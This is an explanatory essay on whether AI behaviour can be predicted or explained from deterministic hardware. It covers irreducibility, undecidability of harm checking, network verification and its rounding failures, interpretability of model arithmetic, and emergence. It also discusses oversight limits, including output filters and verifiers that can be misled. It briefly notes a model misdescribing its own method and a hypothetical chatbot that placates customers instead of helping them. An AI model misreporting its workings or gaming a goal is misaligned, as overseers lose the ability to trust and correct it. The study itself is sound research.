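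## If the machine is deterministic, why not calculate its behaviour in advance?

Suppose a provider removes every source of variation, so that its chatbot always gives the same reply to the same message. Engineers can then calculate any reply in advance, but the only method sure to work is to run the model on that message. Predicting the reply with less computation would require a shortcut. Every gate follows a fixed rule whether or not a shortcut exists, so we can't tell from those rules alone whether there is one.

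### Two rules made of similar gates

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time by the same rule. In Rule 90, a cell's new value is its left neighbour XOR its right neighbour. In Rule 30, it is the left neighbour XOR (the cell itself OR its right neighbour). The first rule needs one gate per cell and the second needs two. Here are the first few steps from a single 1:

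| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. After two steps, a cell's value is (the cell two places to the left XOR the cell itself) XOR (the cell itself XOR the cell two places to the right), using the starting values. The cell itself appears twice, and anything XORed with itself gives 0, so the result is just the XOR of the cells two places away on either side. The same cancellation means that four steps combine the cells four places away, eight steps combine the cells eight places away, and so on for each further power of two.

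A million steps need only seven such jumps, because 1,000,000 = 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64. Starting from a single 1, each jump replaces every 1 with two, so the millionth row has exactly 128 ones among its 2,000,001 cells. Their positions, counted from the centre, are the sums we get by putting a plus or minus sign before each of the seven numbers. The centre cell must be 0, because 524,288 is larger than the other six numbers combined, so no choice of signs makes the sum zero.

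This doesn't work for Rule 30, because it uses OR, which doesn't cancel. Once one input to an OR gate is 1, the other makes no difference to the output. A computer needs about half a trillion cell updates to find the centre cell after a million steps by running the rule. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) states that "No shortcut is known".

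We can't tell whether a shortcut exists just by looking at which gates a rule uses, so Rule 30's OR gate doesn't fully explain why it is hard to predict. In Rule 22, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of the three cells above it is 1. Like Rule 30, this rule can't be computed with XOR gates alone. But it produces a regular nested pattern from a single 1, and *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) uses it as a contrast with Rule 30.

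### Computational irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s and suspects that many systems are like this, including Rule 30. Popular accounts sometimes present this suspicion as established. For example, Pioneer Works' *Picture This* says that a formula gives an idealised planet's position after a million orbits, but that no such formula exists for Rule 30.

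Wolfram himself is more careful. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column:

1. Does it ever start to repeat?
2. Do 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take an amount of work that grows at least in proportion to n?

Running the rule takes work proportional to n², and Wolfram expects someone could improve on this a little. He strongly suspects the answer to the third question is yes, but says he has no proof.

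Mathematicians have made some progress since then. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column can settle permanently on 0 or on 1 if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of 1s. That excludes the simplest kind of repetition, but the paper leaves open whether a column could end up alternating between 0 and 1. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine with a fixed number of internal states would need at least 8,191 of them to read the binary digits of n from right to left and output the nth centre cell. This makes a very simple formula less likely, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut.

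Some features of Rule 30 are easy to forecast, even though its centre column looks random. The left side of the pattern contains visible regularities. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, calculated 121 diagonals near the right edge up to row 2^40, about a trillion rows down. The centre column has 500,025,038 ones in its first billion steps, so we can expect about half of the next billion cells to be ones. We can forecast this frequency without a shortcut for calculating any individual cell.

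### What mathematicians have proved

Irreducibility is surprisingly hard to define exactly. It is too strict to call a process irreducible only if every program that finds its nth state has to go through all the earlier states. A program could store every state with its bits flipped and flip them back at the end, which would avoid the earlier states but would hardly be a shortcut. The definition also can't be about a single value of n, because for any one value there is a program that simply prints the answer.

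Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, deal with both problems. They consider programs that compute an automaton's nth state for every n. They call the automaton irreducible if every such program has to produce, in order, data from which the earlier states can be recovered in much less time than an average step of the most efficient simulation. They prove that no program can find the nth state of an irreducible automaton faster than that simulation, except by a constant factor.

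The theorem doesn't show which processes are irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye describe that as an open problem and list candidates, including Rule 30, the nth prime number, and 2^n written in decimal. The last looks like a poor candidate, because a program can compute 2^1,000,000 with 19 squarings and six doublings, skipping most of the powers in between.

No method can substantially speed up every program. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture. It follows from a theorem that, for a wide range of time limits, some problems can't be solved within the limit but can be solved with slightly more time. A universal shortcut would make those problems solvable within the limit, which contradicts the theorem. Idealised transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any polynomial-time computation, so no shortcut can work for all of them either. There may still be a shortcut for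 a particular chatbot.

Nobody has proved that any trained language model is irreducible, and there is good evidence that parts of what these models do can be predicted with less computation. In speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. When Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested this at Google in 2022, a model with 77 million weights correctly predicted about three-quarters of the tokens that a model with 11 billion would produce in a translation task. The small model was a shortcut for single tokens but much less useful for whole replies. If each prediction had an independent 75% chance of being right, the small model would get 20 tokens in a row right only about 0.3% of the time without corrections.

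*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* goes much further, arguing from theorems by Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI must behave irreducibly. Those theorems show that no general method answers certain questions about all programs or all statements, but a particular run may still have a shortcut. For example, Rule 110, another cellular automaton, can carry out any computation given the right starting row, but a row of 0s stays all 0s forever.

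*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) claims that every truly autonomous system must be unpredictable from outside. The paper's formal definition of irreducibility requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about as long as the running time. But the process itself is a program that does this, and its length stays the same however long it runs, so no long-running process could meet the definition.

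### Inputs that nobody has written yet

Even a perfect shortcut for calculating a model's output would need the model's input. The shop can't calculate how its chatbot will answer next Tuesday's complaints, because customers haven't written them yet. It also can't work through every possible message in advance. There are roughly 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, and processing them at a trillion a second would take about 3 × 10^74 years. An agent is even harder to forecast, because its later inputs include whatever its tools return.

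Once a message arrives, the shop can still run the model and check the reply before sending it. This forecast gives only a few seconds' notice, but that is enough to stop a bad reply.

An input can also be the forecast itself. Suppose that someone has to predict the output of a single NOT gate by putting the forecast on the gate's input wire:

| Forecast | Gate's actual output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
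| 1 | 0 |

If a NOT gate receives a forecast of its own output as input, the forecast is always wrong, even though the gate is deterministic and its truth table has only two rows. More knowledge or computing power wouldn't help, because a correct forecast would have to equal its own opposite. A second person who watches the input wire without feeding a forecast into the gate can predict the output correctly every time.

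This depends on how the system responds. If the gate passed its input on, both forecasts would come true. Forecasts of frequencies can also come true after being announced. Suppose the chatbot can read the shop's published forecast of its escalation rate, and its actual rate is 60% minus half the forecast. A forecast of 40% then comes true, because 60 − 20 = 40. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, pointed out in 1954 that some public forecast of this kind will be correct as long as the response to the forecast has no sudden jumps.

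### The halting problem and its limits

Turing used a similar trick in 1936 to prove that no checker can solve the halting problem, which is to tell reliably which programs eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would loop forever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

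Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply this result to AI safety. They imagine a checker that can tell whether any program will harm people. Someone could give it a program with two instructions:

1. Run program T on input I, sealed off from the world.
2. Then do something harmful.

This program causes harm only if T eventually stops, so a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no perfect harm checker exists. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs compute, provided some programs have it and others don't.

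The proof is sound, but it only concerns a checker that has to be right about every program. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that it holds "only for arbitrary programs". A checker can certify, for example, that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. But no checker can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones, a point that *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) develops for AI agents. An organisation could accept this and use only systems that it can check. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would need to be too general for such restrictions, but this is an assumption about superintelligence and not part of the proof.

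The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. Without new inputs, it must either stop within 2^M steps or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, then, we can find out whether it ever stops by running it for 2^M steps.

We can't run most machines long enough to see them repeat. A machine with just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some machines repeat much sooner, but we can't rely on that. Wolfram ran Rule 30 on rings of cells, where the pattern must eventually repeat, and found that the period grew roughly as 2^(0.63n) for rings of n cells. If this trend continued, a ring of 300 cells would take about 10^57 steps to repeat.

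Another way to avoid undecidability is to force the system to stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an ordinary neural network always finishes after a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, a checker can try all 2^L inputs and examine each output. This makes the question decidable, but checking every input is impractical for inputs of any useful size. An agent that keeps calling the model may also run forever unless engineers limit the number of steps.

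*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* (2026) responds to this kind of workaround. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can check any one finite system, but uses a theorem from 1950 to show that no procedure can decide whether a safety property holds for all possible finite systems. This matters to someone who wants one certificate to cover every future design, but it doesn't prevent the shop from checking the one chatbot it uses.

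Melo and colleagues suggest a method that takes less work than checking every input. A second program checks each output before anyone sees it and substitutes a harmless reply if the output fails. The shop could block any message that contains an address other than the customer's own. It could then guarantee that no customer receives such a message, whatever the input, without having to predict the model's behaviour. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the checking program, and it is much easier to write a program that recognises an address than one that recognises bad advice.

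### Proving things about a finite network

Suppose we want a guarantee about the network itself, with no filter. Trying every input is too slow, but a proof might cover many inputs at once. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that checking a property of a network is NP-complete if its neurons use the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but every known method for finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

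Neurons can act as logic gates, which helps to explain why. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then max(0, a + b − 1) is a AND b, and 1 − a is NOT a. With these, we can turn a logic puzzle with hundreds of conditions into a network that outputs 1 only when its input satisfies them all. (A few extra neurons deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) To prove that the network never outputs 1, we would have to prove that the puzzle has no solution. Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed that the problem is already this hard for networks with one hidden layer.

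NP-completeness describes the worst cases, and real networks may be easier. Katz and colleagues tested their method, Reluplex, on an experimental system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system used 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons of this type. Each neuron is either "on", when it passes its number through, or "off", when it outputs 0. If we know which neurons are on, the network is just linear arithmetic, and ordinary methods can check it quickly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 on-off patterns, so Reluplex considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to.

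The method worked, although some of the proofs took many hours. It proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within a stated range of distances and speeds. Proofs like this cover infinitely many inputs, so they provide a guarantee that no amount of testing could. The method also found an input that violated one of the other properties.

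Verifiers have since become much more powerful. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025 and can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. However, these proofs usually cover only a small region around one input. A typical proof shows that no slight change to the pixels of a particular photograph will change its label. The shop wants to know whether any message could make its chatbot reveal a customer's address, which would require a proof about far more inputs and a network with billions of weights. "Reveal an address" is also hard to state as a formula, because the chatbot could spell the address backwards or describe how to get there.

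### When a proof doesn't match the chip

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the chip rounds after every operation. The machine with three significant digits got either 1000 or 1010 for 1000 + 4 + 4, depending on the order. Suppose a network on that machine does something dangerous only if this total is at least 1010. The exact total is 1008, so a proof in real numbers shows that the dangerous case never happens, but on the machine it happens when the 4s are added first.

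Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that this gap affects real verifiers. They found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified that no image so close to the original could fool it. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision and order of the chip's additions. They could mislead every verifier they tested with such networks. Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but that isn't enough, because their guarantees still apply to the exact network rather than the rounded one that runs on the chip.

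Jia and Rinard searched for images on which rounding would break a proof, and Szász and colleagues designed their networks to make this happen, so neither study measures how often an ordinary proof fails. For an ordinary network, a proof that leaves a wide enough margin should survive rounding. For instance, if a total must stay below 1,000 and the proof shows that it never exceeds 900, a rounding error of 10 wouldn't matter. If the margin is too small, the proof has to follow the operations in the order the hardware performs them, which on a busy service can change with the batch size. Batch-invariant kernels would stop batch size from affecting the order, and whole-number arithmetic would remove the rounding of sums, but neither would make the proof easy. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) showed that checking the exact bits of a network that uses low-precision whole numbers can be even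 harder, in theory, than checking its idealised version.

### Can anyone predict a smarter agent?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives an argument that has nothing to do with gates or running time. He claims to prove that people can't consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
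2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

The third step is doubtful because it ignores how the person makes the prediction. Anyone can predict a chess program's next move by running a copy with the same settings. Playing that move in a tournament is a well-known way to cheat, and it doesn't make the person a good chess player. If we count the person and the computer together as one smart predictor, the contradiction disappears, since the definition only compares the superintelligence with people. The argument therefore can't rule out prediction by replay, and at best applies to people who have to work out the decision for themselves.

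Even where Yampolskiy's proof applies, it shows only that each person will get at least one of the system's decisions wrong. Other decisions may be easy to predict. When a chess player has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it as well as a grandmaster can. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical predictions that are better than chance, and says his result limits how good they can be, but the proof gives no figure for that limit.

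The argument is still partly right. A person who could reliably work out a chess program's best moves without help would play as well as the program. A system that is better than us at a task will often choose actions we wouldn't have thought of, so we shouldn't expect to list them all in advance. The same would be true of a very intelligent animal or a human genius, so this isn't a consequence of digital hardware.

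A common reply is that we can sometimes forecast an outcome even when we can't forecast the actions that lead to it. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict which move it would make, but they had good reason to expect it to win most games. Yampolskiy quotes a discussion of this from Arbital, a website about AI alignment. According to it, as a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final result. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics let us exclude some futures however intelligent the machines are.

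The reply works well for chess because the programmers wrote the goal into the machine and could test how well it played. With a language model, training sets the weights, and nobody can simply read from them what the model will aim for in a new situation. A forecast of the outcome can also leave out how the model will achieve it, which may be what people most want to know. Yampolskiy points out that there are many routes to any goal and that most of them are unsafe. The shop might correctly predict that a very capable chatbot will reduce open complaints to nearly zero, but still not know whether it will solve customers' problems or persuade them to give up.

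## Does knowing what every gate does explain what a model does?

A language model can get a sum wrong even if the chip it runs on does all of its own arithmetic correctly. The chip's adder gives the right total whenever the numbers and the result fit in its bits, but when someone asks a chatbot to add two numbers, the software doesn't normally send them to the adder as numbers. The model receives them as tokens and adds them using a method it learned in training.

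In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models that were current in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model to add two random numbers of equal length and give only the answer, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that had to work without running code fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program that used the chip's own arithmetic. Its remaining errors came from not using a program or from miscopying the result.

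Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. A model either lined the numbers up wrongly, as if one of them had extra zeros at the end, or it carried a 1 when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. These made up 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, a pattern nobody could have found in the chip's wiring diagram. Its software cuts numbers into three-digit tokens, so any other length leaves a shorter token at the end, and Bie and colleagues suggest that this makes the numbers harder to line up.

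### How a language model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often matches something people can recognise, such as "a number ending in 6". The researchers then traced which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model computed the answer.

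Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two calculations in parallel. One estimates the total by adding 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using the memorised fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign of this method in the features. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Asking a model how it works is therefore not enough to find out.

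Researchers can also use the features to predict what the model does in other tasks. The "6 and 9" feature is active when the model completes some academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 and 9" features with "9 and 9" features, the model changed the year to 1998, as expected, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

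Not every test gave the expected result. In the original sum, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, but the model answered 91. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also treats the way attention moves information between positions in the text as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to some positions more than others.

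### Where the wrong digits come from

Later work explains some of the carrying errors. A model writes its answer from left to right, so each digit has to include any carry from columns it hasn't written yet. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11. That makes 140 + 11 = 151, so 1 carries into the hundreds column.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They found that its internal activity varies smoothly with the fractional value (1.51 in this example), not just with the whole number that should be carried. They propose that the model estimates this value imperfectly and then rounds the estimate down. If the true value is 0.98 and the model's estimate is 1.02, it carries a 1 that it shouldn't. Errors should then be most common when the true value is close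 to a whole number, and they were. This explanation also fits the errors in the larger models, since a column total of 9 puts the value just below 1 and a total of 10 puts it at 1 or just above.

Wen and colleagues use "noise" to mean the error in the estimate, not electrical noise. With greedy decoding and repeatable kernels, the model would make the same mistake every time it was given the same sum. The researchers could often read the correct digit from the model's internal activity even when it wrote the wrong one, and they corrected many errors by checking whether the model's column total and estimated carry were consistent with its answer.

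The explanation doesn't extend to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems, and the errors didn't follow the pattern for addition. In small Qwen models, a wrong digit near the right-hand end of the answer usually had the correct parity (odd or even), so a model might write 4 instead of 8 but was less likely to write 7. Further left, more of the wrong digits were off by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the models track a digit's parity more reliably than its value.

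Researchers therefore have partial explanations of two arithmetic operations in a few models, and arithmetic is much easier to study than a chatbot's decision to refuse a refund. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that a model's learned strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### Levels of description

None of these explanations mentions a logic gate. They belong to a different level of description, which is the vocabulary someone uses to describe a system. In 1982, David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which we might understand a system that processes information. We can apply them both to a chip's adder and to the model's answer to 36 + 59:

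| Level | The chip's adder | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| What problem does it solve? | Adding two binary numbers | Predicting the text that comes after "36+59=" |
| What steps does it use? | Adds each column and passes on the carry | Estimates the total, finds the last digit and combines them |
| What carries out the steps? | Transistors wired as gates | Transistors wired as gates |

The last row is the same for both, so it can't tell us why one of them makes carrying errors and the other doesn't.

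An essay on minds and computers in The New Atlantis describes a computer as a stack of levels, from transistors up to the picture on the screen. "I clicked the mouse and the file opened" and a list of everything the transistors did can both correctly describe the same event. But it may be impossible in practice to work out the first description from the second. If a friend gave you a long list of instructions such as "decide whether these two numbers are equal", you could follow every one perfectly without discovering that you were sorting the books on someone's shelf.

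In that example, whoever wrote the instructions already had the idea of sorting books, so there is an original description to recover. Nobody wrote such a description for a trained model. Researchers have to work out which concepts describe it well, and a simple set of concepts may not always exist.

The complete list would also contain trillions of gate outputs for every token, because a model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 billion multiply-and-adds to produce one token, and each of these uses at least several hundred gates. None of those outputs would be labelled as representing the number 36.

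### The same weights on different chips

Philosophers call something multiply realisable if it can exist in different physical forms, as a song can exist on vinyl or as a computer file. A trained model is multiply realisable. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company runs Claude on three families of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The chips need different low-level software, and Anthropic aims to give users the same quality of reply on all of them. Differences in rounding may change individual replies, but earlier tests on different GPU set-ups suggest that they have little effect on how often a model is right.

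One GPU can also run many different models. Suppose a shop tries two chatbots on the same machine, and one refuses most refunds while the other grants them. The gates and wiring are identical, so they can't explain the difference. The shop has to look at the weights, the prompt or the settings.

This argument is only about differences between models, so the chip may still affect what all models have in common, such as rounding errors or the preference for designs that run well in parallel. The argument also assumes that different chips run the model in nearly the same way, which takes a lot of engineering work and sometimes fails.

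### A chip with every transistor known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether people could learn to understand a system from its gates if they had complete data and good methods of analysis. They studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 switching transistors, and built a simulator that shows the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and studied them with standard methods from neuroscience.

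One of these methods is to see what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by leaving it permanently on, and checked whether the simulated machine could still draw the first frame of each game:

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | About 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

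The 186 transistors perform simple functions, such as helping to add two bits, and a game fails without one if it needs that function while starting up. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors", which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The results would probably not apply to a fourth game.

Their other methods had similar problems. The activity of five transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none directly controlled it. Another method reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns. Some matched real signals, such as the chip's clock, but the patterns didn't reveal that the processor repeatedly reads an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. Engineering students learn about this cycle early, and Jonas and Kording used it as their standard for a satisfying explanation.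 *A dynamical perspective*, a later article on single-cell biology, compares these results to research on how genes control one another, where scientists have plenty of data but often no satisfying account of the mechanism.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions. The simulated machine started the games but nobody played them, so the researchers saw only a narrow range of what the chip can do. They say that disabling transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also used fairly old methods and say that newer ones might do better. They conclude that neuroscientists wouldn't understand the chip with their current approaches, not that they never could. A brain also differs from a processor in many ways, so methods that fail on one might work on the other.

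Damaging the processor was also unlikely to show what makes Donkey Kong different from Space Invaders, because the three games differ in their programs, which aren't part of the processor. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of neuroscience, but it makes the experiment more relevant to AI, because two models on the same GPU also differ in what the chip is running.

People who study language models can avoid some of these difficulties. Lindsey and colleagues recorded how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which is close to the repeated single operation that Jonas and Kording wanted. The researchers studying the model could also change a feature and see whether the answer changed, which matters because a feature, like the five transistors, can be active at the right moment without having the role it seems to have.

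### When the low level is the explanation

A defender of the gate-level account could reply that it leaves nothing out. If the record includes every stored bit, it contains the weights and the prompt, so everything at the higher levels follows from it. On this view, a description of the model's features is only a rough summary of what the gates do.

The record of one run fixes the reply exactly, but we can learn little from it about what would have happened with a different input. To find out about 46 + 59, we would have to run the model again. The account of 36 + 59 is incomplete and led to one wrong prediction, but its rule about last digits applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums that Lindsey and colleagues used. Even when a network's trained parts are themselves logic gates with known truth tables, it can be hard to say why the network labels a photograph as a cat.

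Sometimes the cause of a model's behaviour lies outside its features and weights. In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's replies had got worse, and Anthropic eventually found three separate faults. In the first, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had set up for much longer texts, a fault unrelated to chips or arithmetic. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic.

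The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPUs. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply. Anthropic reversed the change about a week later. Searching the weights would not have explained why Claude had switched to Thai, because they weren't the cause.

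The third fault involved number formats and the compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chip. It developed in stages:

1. The model calculated token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler made some steps faster by using 32-bit numbers. Different parts of the calculation could then disagree about which token was most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
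2. In late August 2025, engineers fixed the disagreement and removed the workaround.
3. The workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and on TPUs this sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The faults were hard to trace. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The third fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Detailed user reports helped separate the problems. Engineers reproduced the third fault with a short piece of code that went wrong on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, which showed that the problem was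 below the level of the model. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens and used 32-bit numbers for more of the steps. It confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

Even here, the problem was in the software that gave the chip its instructions, and Anthropic reported no faulty gates. The essay in The New Atlantis says we can understand each level of a computer without referring to the others, but this is true only while the levels below work correctly.

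### How to tell which level to look at

The way engineers found the compiler fault suggests a general test, which is to keep the weights, prompt and sampling settings the same while changing the chip, kernels, compiler or number format. If the behaviour disappears, the explanation is in the hardware or the software close to it. If the behaviour stays the same on different systems but changes with the weights or the prompt, the explanation is in the model. For example, a shop whose chatbot refuses too many refunds could send the same complaints to the same model on another kind of chip. If the refusal rate doesn't change, studying the chip more closely wouldn't help explain the refusals.

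The shop should compare rates over many replies, because rounding can change a single reply. The right level for explaining a single reply depends on what we want to know about it. For example, the kernels and the batch size explained why a few replies said Richard Feynman was born in "New York City" rather than "Queens, New York". The weights explained why the model gave those two answers nearly equal scores, and why none of the replies said Paris.

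The test can miss a low-level cause that every system shares. For example, if all the chips in the comparison use 16-bit numbers, a problem caused by that format may appear on all of them, so 32-bit numbers are worth trying too. The test also finds what causes a behaviour now, which may not be what caused it originally. If an undetected chip error during training changed the weights, any resulting faulty behaviour would continue even on a working chip, and the engineers would have to correct the weights.

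## Does the hardware explain abilities and behaviours that nobody planned?

The amount of computation used to train a model strongly affects what it can do, but how the chips work explains very little about particular abilities. Models trained on the same kind of chip can differ in whether they can add three-digit numbers, or whether they generate claims that AI should enslave humans. These differences come from the size of the network, the training text and sometimes the random seed. People often call unplanned abilities and behaviours "emergent", a word with several meanings.

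### What "emergent" means

Broadly, an emergent behaviour is something a whole system does that its makers didn't specify and that isn't evident from its parts. Scientists and philosophers have tried to define the term more precisely.

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys a few simple laws but denied that people can therefore work out from those laws what large systems will do. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, 30 years before anyone explained it.

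Anderson also showed how size can affect behaviour. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and does this a tenth as often. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never do it. The same laws govern all three, so emergence in this sense is compatible with fully deterministic parts.

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a stricter test in *Weak Emergence* (1997). As *Strengthening Weak Emergence* summarises it, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if nobody can derive it from the starting state and the rules except by simulation. This is close to computational irreducibility. The millionth row of Rule 90 fails the test because a shortcut exists, while Rule 30's centre column may pass. Critics object that the definition describes what people can work out rather than the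 system itself. If they are right, a behaviour could stop being emergent once someone finds a shortcut.

Machine learning researchers usually call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) do in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use a more demanding definition from complexity science, in which a few high-level variables can replace a huge number of details, as temperature replaces the motions of all the molecules in a gas. To show emergence in this sense, researchers would have to find those variables as well as a higher test score.

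### More computation, smaller errors

The amount of hardware is what matters most. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

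In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as the amount of computation in training grows. For the GPT-3 family of models, the company reported this fit:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the loss and C is the computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Making C ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.895. Starting from a loss of 2.57 at one petaflop/s-day, we can therefore extrapolate to the full-size GPT-3, which used 3,640:

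| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 2.06 | 12.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 15.8% |
| 3,640 | 1.73 | 17.7% |

OpenAI reported that the trend from its earlier, smaller models continued with only small deviations as computation increased another hundredfold. For GPT-4, it used a similar formula with an added constant, because no model can predict text perfectly. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

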